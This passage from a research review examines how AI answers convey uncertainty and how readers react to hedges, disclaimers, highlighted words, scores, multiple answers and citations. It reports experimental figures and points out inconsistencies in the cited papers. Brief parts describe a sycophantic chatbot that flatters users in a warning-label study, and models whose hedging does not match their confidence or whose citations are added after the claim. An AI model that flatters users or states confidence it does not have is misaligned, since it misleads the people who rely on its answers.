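A hedge placed at random could improve discrimination, probably because it prompted people to look elsewhere, and what they found exposed some of the wrong answers. However, this analysis was exploratory, and within each group, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between hedged and unhedged answers.

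The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of correct ones by 3.0. If readers always reacted this way, randomly placed hedges would increase the number of right decisions only when more than about 26 percent of the AI's answers were wrong. Many systems are wrong less often than that on ordinary questions, so their hedges help only if they appear mainly on wrong answers.

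### Why the first person may work better

Kim and colleagues suggest that first-person messages make a warning stronger because they engage people more, as earlier research on persuasion has found. Participants' comments suggest another possible reason. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7 percent of the first-person group mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4 percent of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent of the first-person group). Someone who reads "It's not clear" may conclude that doctors don't know either and that searching is pointless, while "I'm not sure" leaves open the possibility that another source has the answer.

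The advantage of first-person hedges is less certain than the table of results suggests. When the researchers compared the two kinds of hedge directly, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. The impersonal hedge lowered agreement with individual answers more, from 84.7 to 70.9 percent, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5 to 73.4 percent, which was not significant. First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system. Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group rejected it 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent in the group that never saw hedges.

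The word "I" can also increase trust. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) found that people rated information as more accurate and less risky when the system providing it called itself "I" instead of "the system", though only in one context. Kim and colleagues warn that first-person statements of *confidence* could therefore worsen overreliance.

The phrase should also depend on why the answer is doubtful. "It's not clear" suits a question on which good sources conflict, and "I'm not sure" suits a fact the model may have failed to recall.

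When a question is too vague to answer, the system can ask for the missing details, but this has a side effect. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, an answer about the lock might meet a person's request for a professional installer but miss the one-week deadline.

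People who had answered the assistant's questions felt it understood them better. They spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the answer that one of the questions had covered. The answers they received also fitted their preferences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more personal answer.

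### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

When an answer has no hedge, readers have to infer its reliability from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these inferences with the models' own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

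People then read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations the models normally wrote. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
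|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a model can contain information about its uncertainty that hardly reaches the reader. People also overestimated how often the models were right.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations that 179 people saw. The model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although the longer text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words, which the analysis did not treat as a real difference. A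 hedge at the start of a long, detailed answer may therefore lose some of its effect.

The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, they kept only the judgements where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence, such as "not sure" on an answer with low model confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was better calibrated than in the first experiment and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no reader used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence.

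Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants recognise which answers to doubt, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answer, they chose the model's option 82 percent of the time. When they chose something else, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's option would have been right 39 percent of the time. They didn't know enough to correct the answers they doubted. Participants who answered medical questions in the study by Kim and colleagues could search the web, which may explain why hedges helped them find more correct answers.

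### "Likely", "pretty sure" and 70 percent

Small changes in wording can have large effects. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase, in a simulated trivia task without real model answers:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
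| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so differences of a few points mean little. But the gap between the first two phrases and the rest is very large. A designer who wants readers to check an answer before using it may find that "I'm not sure, maybe" makes nearly all of them drop it. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people still accepted most of the answers that began "I'm not sure, but". Those answers also gave reasons and sources, and people had to say yes or no to every question.

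People also interpret the same phrase differently depending on the event it describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a discussion of how models put doubt into words, reviews earlier research showing that people take a phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. When two events are equally common, people take the phrase to mean a higher probability for the one with more severe consequences. If allergic shock and a mild rash were equally common, "There's a chance of a reaction" might therefore suggest a higher probability when the reaction is shock.

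Numbers avoid this ambiguity, but the evidence that they improve decisions is mixed. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which showing an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance. They also cite research in which people, including experts, often misread numbers and charts of uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues showed one group a single uncertainty percentage, drawn as a bar, for each medical answer. Compared with people who saw no score, this group became less confident in their own answers, but their accuracy did not reliably improve.

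The score in that experiment came from asking GPT-4o mini how sure it was, and the researchers deliberately kept cases in which it was overconfident. A percentage can prevent readers from misunderstanding a model's confidence, but it can't make that confidence accurate. A percentage may also look more exact than it is. "About 70 percent sure" is easier to justify than "71.3 percent sure" when the estimate comes from ten sampled answers.

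### Do a model's hedges match its confidence?

A hedge can fail because its wording doesn't match the model's confidence or because that confidence doesn't match the facts. Researchers call wording "faithful" when it matches the model's confidence. A model that has learned a misprinted date can faithfully write "I'm sure the bridge opened in 1934" and still be wrong.

Mielke and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, observed that models regularly write phrases such as "Obviously" and "I'm not sure, but", and that these phrases are a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, models' ordinary explanations also conveyed little of the models' confidence. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long and detailed answers. Models also write each explanation to fit the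 answer they have already given, which makes it sound assertive.

A developer can have the model revise its own wording, as in one of the *MetaFaith* (2025) prompts, where the model answers, then reviews its answer and rephrases it to reflect how certain it is. A developer can also calculate confidence separately, for example from repeated answers, and have a program choose the phrase. That requires knowing how people read each phrase. To build a scale of how certain different wordings sound, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had a model write 50 versions of the same answer, from highly confident to a refusal to reply, and had people rate how certain the versions sounded.

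### Warnings that never change

A fixed footnote such as Gemini's can't show readers which answers to check. At most, it could make them more careful in general.

*Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared how disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations and its writing style affect people's trust in it. Warning people beforehand that the chatbot might give false information did not change their trust, while an authoritative style increased it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that disclaimers reduce excessive trust, but it found no such effect.

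A more specific warning can change what people think of a system without changing what they do. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that flatters users and takes their side. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat throughout:

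- The basic banner, which only disclosed that they were talking to an AI, made no significant difference to how people saw the chatbot.
- A banner that disclosed the sycophancy made the chatbot seem less objective.
- A banner that also described the effects of sycophancy lowered ratings of the chatbot's answers as well, but only by 0.14 standard deviations, a small difference.

None of the banners reduced the influence of the chatbot's advice much, and people who saw the stronger warnings felt just as understood and cared for. The experiment concerned personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to look up, so a warning about facts might work better.

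*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on chatbots that speak for organisations such as banks and hospitals, calls the evidence that general warnings change behaviour "weak and mixed". In one experiment it describes, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false statements. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), the review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and acting on the result. Most studies measured only reliance, so they can't show which step a warning failed at.

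Some companies have dropped medical disclaimers. O'Donnellar, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks this makes people worry less about false medical advice and use the chatbots more. If fixed disclaimers have as little effect as these experiments suggest, removing them may not change much. But companies have a similar reason to avoid first-person hedges, which did make people less willing to use the system.

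### Do readers stop noticing hedges?

The main objection to hedges is that readers learn to ignore them when a model uses them everywhere. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people who repeatedly see similar disclaimers come to treat them as background text, and may even take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. The crew of the ship Kea Trader largely overlooked their caution message.

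Frequent hedging is also hard to avoid because models are not very good at telling which of their answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that a model with a 25 percent error rate would have to discard more than half its correct answers to reduce the rate to 5 percent. If it hedged the answers it would otherwise discard, readers would see hedges on about 61 of every 100 answers, at least 38 of them correct and about 23 wrong.

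The experiments so far give this objection only limited support. Kim and colleagues hedged half the answers at random, and people still used those answers less and searched more. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, each person judged 40 answers with randomly assigned wording, and on average their confidence still varied with the wording. But the average could hide a weakening of this effect towards the end, and both teams observed people only once, so their results don't show what happens after months of daily use.

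Frequent hedges may also drive people away before they learn to ignore them. One participant in the medical experiment found the system so "non-committal" that they felt unable to trust it. A user who reacts this way could switch to a chatbot that hedges less, even if it makes more mistakes.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested a fixed reminder to verify each piece of advice, suggests that such reminders may work best for new users or in short interactions, as when students occasionally use a tutoring chatbot. For longer use, it proposes varying the reminder or showing it only when errors are especially likely. Both are hypotheses. A direct test would follow two groups for several weeks and show them the same number of hedges, mostly on wrong answers in one group and at random in the other. If only the group with random hedges stopped responding to them, the problem would be hedges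 that don't help readers find errors. A model could then hedge often without losing its readers' attention, as long as it hedged mostly on wrong answers.

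## Do readers act on marks and alternatives shown inside the answer?

A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show readers which part to doubt, such as one guessed figure among ten well-supported statements. Designers can instead highlight doubtful words, score each step of the reasoning, or print several answers to the same question. In experiments, marks inside the answer helped people choose between cars and sped up programmers, but they did not help people answer medical questions.

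### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

In their experiment with medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues showed four groups of 48 people the same eight answers from GPT-4o mini. One wrong answer stated that the allergy medicine Benadryl does not contain more antihistamine than Rhinocort, a corticosteroid nasal spray. Each group saw a different display:

- The first group saw plain text.
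- The second saw uncertain words shaded in red and could hover over a word for the exact figure.
- The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty score based on the model's own estimate.
- The fourth saw a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer.

Participants could then follow the source links in the answer or search the web in a panel beside it before answering yes or no.

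| | No marks | Words | Steps | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI answers accepted | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Correct ones accepted | 82.7% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| Wrong ones accepted | 51.7% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 55.1% |
| Discrimination | 31.0 points | 31.3 points | 30.1 points | 21.5 points |
| Participants' own answers correct | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |

Shaded words significantly raised overall acceptance, and the other two displays did not. No display significantly changed how often people answered correctly. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so a person's accuracy should be 50 percent plus half their discrimination. The last two rows therefore measure nearly the same thing.

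Discrimination, or how much more often people accepted correct answers than wrong ones, was lowest with a single percentage, but this may be chance. It was 9.5 points lower than in the group without marks, and that difference would have a standard error of about 6.5 points even if every judgement were independent. The paper also found no significant interaction, so there is no reliable sign that the displays changed discrimination.

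The low figure is still surprising, because the uncertainty scores were quite informative. The wrong answers had scores of 87, 75, 55 and 42 percent, while three of the correct ones had 52, 21 and 7 percent. If each of these wrong answers is paired with each of these correct ones, the wrong answer has the higher score in 11 of the 12 pairs. Some participants in the groups with marks complained that they did not know how the system had arrived at its scores, or that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers.

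Participants who saw scores for reasoning steps searched the web on 24.7 percent of questions, compared with 34.2 percent without marks, and more often reported relying on the AI. They also clicked on fewer links, but the size of that drop is unclear. The paper reports a click rate of 31.8 percent for this group overall, but 11.8 percent for correct answers and 20.4 percent for wrong ones, and an overall rate can't be higher than both of its parts.

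This group searched on 33.9 percent of wrong answers but only 15.7 percent of correct ones, while people who saw plain text or shaded words did not check wrong answers significantly more often than correct ones. Searching more often on wrong answers did not lead to better decisions, probably because a search helps only if it turns up the relevant fact and the reader recognises it. One participant described checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. Others found that some of the source links did not work.

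Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that shading individual words reassures readers, which would explain the higher acceptance. Most words in an answer have little or no shading, and a reader may take that as a good sign. Shading also leaves the claim as easy to read as before, much as two-variable map colours left an unsupported pattern visible. Some participants described the shading as a guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

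The same shading could look like a success with a more accurate AI. If 90 percent of the answers were correct and people accepted correct and wrong answers at the rates in the table, shaded words would raise the number of right decisions from 79 to 84 out of 100. The number would rise simply because readers accepted more answers from a system that is usually right.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in scoring method and design. The word scores came from token probabilities, and the others came from the model's statements about itself. People may have searched less when they saw the steps because a diagram of arguments looks thorough, regardless of its scores. The researchers let the displays differ in these ways because real systems would too.

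Some results in the paper's table also differ from those in its text. The figures given here are from the text. For example, acceptance of wrong answers without marks is 47.2 percent in the table but 51.7 percent in the text. If the table is correct, discrimination without marks would be about 35 points, higher than with any of the displays.

### Marking code that needs changing

Token probabilities can also point to the wrong places in computer code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks. For each task, the programmers had ten minutes to correct faulty code from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. They could run unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right output, as often as they liked.

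Each programmer did one task without marks, one with marks on tokens that had a probability below 0.694, and one with marks on tokens that people were likely to edit. The researchers found the likely edits by asking six other programmers to correct each piece of code, and marked whatever at least four of them had changed. The two kinds of marks covered almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters across the three tasks.

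In one task, the code had to write a number in base 7, but it added an extra "0" to every result. The low-probability marks fell on correct, ordinary words such as "class", "if" and "return". The likely-edit version marked only the extra "0".

| | No marks | Low-probability marks | Likely-edit marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
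| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added to the code | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the marks (1 to 7) | | 2.93 | 3.92 |

With likely-edit marks, programmers finished significantly faster than with low-probability marks and added significantly less code than with no marks. The differences in tests passed were not significant. Because so many people ran out of time, the experiment was a poor test of whether marks help programmers eventually write correct code.

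Programmers might have changed the likely-edit tokens anyway, so Vasconcelos and colleagues compared how often they changed the same tokens with and without marks. Programmers changed 64.7 percent of them with marks and 46.5 percent without. For the low-probability tokens, the figures were 26.1 and 23.2 percent. Programmers apparently looked at a marked token, saw nothing wrong and left it alone. One said there were so many low-probability marks that they were noise, "so I completely ignored it".

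The likely-edit marks were close to an answer key, because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected. The researchers suggest training a model on records of programmers' edits, but the experiment does not show how well such predictions would work.

Accurate marks still left programmers with questions. One did not know whether to delete the marked code or add to it, and another wanted to see an explanation when hovering over a mark. On average, programmers rated even the better marks only about neutral for usefulness. But most reacted badly to a design with one confidence score for the whole piece of code, since it would not help them find the error.

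### Red numbers in a car comparison

Marks helped most clearly in a shopping task. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two cars for a delivery business. The correct choice was always the car with more cargo space for its length.

In a first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5. Both groups chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time on four routine comparisons, and the AI users took about half as long. The fifth comparison involved a Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI often gave the wrong cargo space. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the AI tended to report the space with the back seats up instead of folded down. On this comparison, 93 percent of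 search engine users chose correctly, but only 47 percent of AI users did. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was suspiciously small for such a large car.

A second experiment with 120 people tested marks on the measurements, this time with the older GPT-3, whose token probabilities were available. A measurement appeared in red if its probability was 50 percent or less. One group saw only the red marks, another also saw green marks on the more probable measurements, and a third saw plain text. All three groups did well on the two easy comparisons. On the hard one, 26 percent chose correctly without marks, 53 percent with red marks, and 58 percent with red and green. The marks therefore made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since they rejected more wrong answers without doing noticeably worse on the easy comparisons.

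The improvement came mainly from people asking the AI again. The table covers participants whose first question asked for a comparison of both cars on both measurements.

| | Asked a useful follow-up on an easy comparison | Asked a useful follow-up on the hard comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Marks | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

Without marks, people checked wrong answers as rarely as correct ones. With marks, they checked about a fifth of the time on the easy comparison and about half the time on the hard one. They took some extra time with the marks, but the marks did not significantly change how reliable they found the tool.

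However, the researchers had arranged for the marks to be accurate and for checking to work. Hidden instructions gave the model the true measurements for every question except the first question about the hard comparison. A low-confidence mark there usually meant a real error, and a second question produced the right figure. An error the model makes consistently would probably be marked green, and asking again would not expose it. The result also depends on a single hard comparison, on which more than 40 percent of people chose the wrong car despite the marks.

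### Why the results differ

The three experiments all used token probabilities, but the results depended on what the researchers marked and how participants could check it.

| Marks | How well they matched errors | How readers could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in medical answers | Loosely, since many words are uncertain only as wording | Source links and web searches on hard questions | More correct and wrong answers accepted |
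| Low-probability code | Poorly, with many marks on correct code | Unit tests | No measurable benefit |
| Code that others had edited | Closely | Unit tests | Faster work and more edits in the marked places |
| Measurements of cars | Closely, by design | Asking again, which gave the right figure | Correct choices on the hard comparison roughly doubled |

A low token probability can reflect doubt about wording or doubt about fact. For numbers, it is more likely to reflect doubt about the value, because once a sentence reaches the number, there are few other ways to write the same fact. A designer could therefore mark only names, dates and amounts. The car experiment does not test that idea separately, because its hidden instructions made the probabilities unusually informative.

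Programmers could easily check marks by running tests at any time, but marks in the wrong places did not help them. The medical percentage ranked answers fairly well but did not improve anyone's decisions. Marks may need to be both accurate and easy to check, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

The participants also started with different habits. People in the medical experiment often searched the web even without marks, and many mentioned earlier bad experiences with AI. In the car experiment, hardly anyone questioned an unmarked answer, so the marks could change behaviour more. The same marks might help less where users are already suspicious.

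### What readers infer from unmarked text

If a system highlights one sentence in an answer, readers may assume that it checked the others and found them correct. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found this reaction to warnings on news headlines.

In the first experiment, 5,271 people in the United States rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half the false headlines, and another group saw no labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 in the group that saw no labels. In the group that saw labels, false headlines scored 0.187 with a label and 0.229 without one. True headlines scored 0.530 in the group that saw no labels and 0.542 in the group that did. The increases for true headlines and unlabeled false headlines were tiny but statistically significant.

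The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp that was much harder to miss. The 1,568 participants used social media and were willing to share political content. They saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and decided which they would consider sharing. One group saw the stamp on 12 of the false headlines, and another also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the true ones.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
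|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headlines with a stamp | | | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, 38.3 percent of participants thought that fact-checkers had verified the others, despite instructions that a headline without a stamp might be unchecked. Adding "TRUE" stamps reduced this share to 16.0 percent.

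It is partly reasonable for readers to trust headlines more when they lack a "FALSE" stamp. Half of all the headlines were true, compared with 16 of the 20 without a stamp. But readers who make this inference also trust the other four more, and those were false.

Whether warnings reduce the spread of falsehoods therefore depends on how many false headlines get one. In the second experiment, a stamp lowered willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while false headlines without a stamp gained 6.4. If *x* is the share of false headlines with a stamp, the two effects cancel out when

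13.7*x* = 6.4(1 − *x*)

which gives *x* = 0.32. Below about a third, the stamps would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. The accuracy ratings in the first experiment put the threshold nearer a quarter. Pennycook and colleagues add that the side effect may be weaker if people believe that most headlines have not been checked.

An AI system that flags only its most doubtful claims could fall below such a threshold. For example, if a strict cut-off caught 24 percent of wrong claims, the other 76 percent would look a little more credible.

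Readers may react differently to AI answers, since "FALSE" is an outside checker's verdict and red shading only expresses doubt. The code experiment is a rough test of this. The averages published by Vasconcelos and colleagues imply that code outside the likely-edit marks survived unchanged about 87 percent of the time, whether or not programmers saw the marks. Seeing the marks does not seem to have made them trust the unmarked code more. But the programmers had unit tests, which are a better guide to whether code is right than a missing mark, and most readers of a written answer have no such test.

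Like "TRUE" stamps, green marks could separate claims the system has checked from claims it has not. They also have a drawback, because people who saw both kinds of stamp became less willing to share true headlines that had neither. In the car experiment, red and green marks together led to more correct choices than red alone, but the gap was five percentage points with about 40 people in each group, so it could easily be due to chance.

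### Two answers instead of one

A system can also show its uncertainty by printing several sampled answers, much as a pixel map or a set of possible hurricane paths does. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 people, using the question of which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Only about 20 percent of people in a pilot knew or guessed the correct answer, the United Kingdom.

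The researchers edited answers from ChatGPT into passages of up to 180 words. Three passages gave the United Kingdom as the answer and three gave Germany, with matching details about universities and research institutions. Each participant read one, two or three passages, and the study covered every combination and order of right and wrong answers. Participants then rated the AI's ability and answered three comprehension questions, one each on the main answer, a detail that depended on the country, and a detail that all the passages shared.

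People who read conflicting passages understood the information better than people who read consistent ones, but they rated the AI as less capable. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three. A conflict may have made people read more closely, while a third passage gave them more text to keep track of.

Lee and colleagues also estimated that, as the AI became more accurate, showing two answers would do less damage to its reputation and help comprehension more. Showing three answers harmed both reputation and comprehension.

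A simple calculation gives an idea of how often two answers would alert a reader. It assumes that there is only one plausible wrong answer, as in the experiment, and that the AI's errors are independent.

| AI accuracy | One answer: wrong | Two answers: they conflict | Two answers: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 48% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% | 4% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5% | 0.25% |

At 80 percent accuracy, a second answer would reduce undetected errors from 20 in 100 questions to 4, but the reader would face conflicting answers on 32 questions and have to find out which is right. The passages may not help, since the one about Germany was as detailed and fluent as the one about the United Kingdom. The experiment measured readers' comprehension and their opinions of the AI, so it does not show whether people who noticed a conflict would check another source.

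Errors are often not independent, however, so two answers may be wrong in the same way and seem to confirm each other. Reading a second answer also takes effort, even when it agrees with the first. Before the main experiment, the researchers compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers and found that the most common difference was in wording alone. A program that groups answers by meaning could spare readers the extra reading by showing a second answer only when it contradicts the first. Readers would then need to know whether the system had compared several answers, or they could mistake an answer that was never compared for one that had passed the comparison.

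## Do sources and checking tools lead readers to check weak claims?

Readers can use a linked source to spot a weak claim only if they open the link and the page addresses the claim. People rarely open the links in Google's AI summaries.

### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing of 900 US adults who let an app record every page they visited in March 2025. About 18 percent of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary.

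| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

AI summaries appear more often for long searches and questions, which may lead to fewer clicks even without a summary. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used the same data and adjusted for the length and form of each search and for differences between people. The gap in clicks on ordinary results remained, but they do not claim that the summaries caused it. Stronger causal evidence comes from a randomised field experiment described in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 percent without making users more satisfied.

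Pew's 1 percent figure includes only clicks on the first three sources in each summary, and a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". Pew repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen different results in March.

It is also hard to tell from a click whether someone was checking a claim. People open sources to read more about a subject, and they can check a summary without opening its sources, by opening an ordinary search result or searching again. Many summaries may not need checking. Still, such a low click rate limits how many errors the links can expose. If 10 percent of summaries contained an important error and every click were on one of those summaries, readers would open a source for only one in ten of the faulty ones.

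People report more clicking in surveys. In a British survey, one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). That figure is a share of people, some of whom may click only occasionally, while Pew measured a share of page visits.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help when people do have a reason to check. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers were a single sentence, and others added an explanation, three links, or both. They chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds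 of South Americans live in Brazil.

The last two columns below follow from the published acceptance rates.

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Participants' own answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
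| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

Discrimination between correct and wrong answers starts below zero because people found the wrong answers to these questions more plausible than the correct ones. Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Sources alone made people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

The best choice depends on how accurate the AI is. If Theta had been right 90 percent of the time and people had accepted answers at the same rates, they would have been right on about 74 percent of questions with explanations and sources, and 69 percent with sources alone.

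The 308 participants opened at least one source for 25.8 percent of the answers that had sources, but 189 of them never opened any. When answers came without an explanation, participants opened sources about as often for correct answers (28.2 percent) as for wrong ones (27.9 percent).

People who opened a source did better:

| | Own answer correct when Theta was right | Own answer correct when Theta was wrong |
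|---|---|---|
| Opened a source | 81.7% | 37.0% |
| Had sources but did not open them | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Had no sources | 72.7% | 19.5% |

The people who chose to open sources may already have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even these people accepted 63 percent of the wrong answers, although the researchers had found the linked pages relevant and generally accurate. Some may have opened a page without finding the relevant passage. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar difficulty in a pilot for their experiment on clarifying questions. Of 21 people, six noticed when an answer broke a requirement stated in the task, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the answer's source.

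The setting probably encouraged checking too. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and the rate of opening sources was 63.8 percent. Sources probably help less at home, where hardly anyone opens them.

Readers can also find errors without opening a source if an answer contradicts itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of South Americans in Brazil. People accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally and on only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues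 suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

### Links that reassure without a click

Sources raised people's confidence even when Theta was wrong. Without explanations, their average confidence in their final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 on those questions, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3 to 47.1 percent. Some of this confidence was justified, because it came from people who had read a source and rejected the wrong answer. But some participants wrote that links alone made an answer more credible, and one called missing links a "red flag".

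Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this reaction with irrelevant links. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got links chosen at random from other participants' questions.

The researchers report that citations increased trust even when they were random, though people trusted random citations less than relevant ones. Five citations did not increase trust significantly more than one. But other research cited in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that more citations make an answer seem more credible, whether or not they support it.

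People could hover over a citation to see its web address, but they did this for only 9.8 percent of the answers with citations. They trusted those answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

Readers can reasonably trust a footnote without checking it when its author would be embarrassed if it proved false. An AI system's citation may not deserve the same trust, because the system may have found the page after writing the claim. In this experiment, the researchers found even the relevant links by running a web search on ChatGPT's finished answer.

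### How often the cited pages support the claims

Two teams measured this for Google's AI Overviews in 2026 and got very different results. The second study was *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026).

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 55,393 trending searches | 3,611 health questions |
| Dates | March and April | September |
| Claims or statements checked | 98,020 | 12,175 |
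| Supported by cited pages | 89.0% | 47.1%, or about 56.7% after correction |

The correction accounts for the checking program's strictness. People who reviewed 100 of its verdicts disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they found support that the program had missed. The corrected figure is still rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 45.3 to 68.6 percent.

Differences in topic account for some of the gap between the two studies. The health questions averaged 44 words and came from a set designed to test chatbots, while many of the trending searches were about sport. The teams also measured support differently. Xu and colleagues split sentences into single facts and accepted support from any page that the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues judged whole statements against the pages attached to them, so one unsupported detail could make a statement fail.

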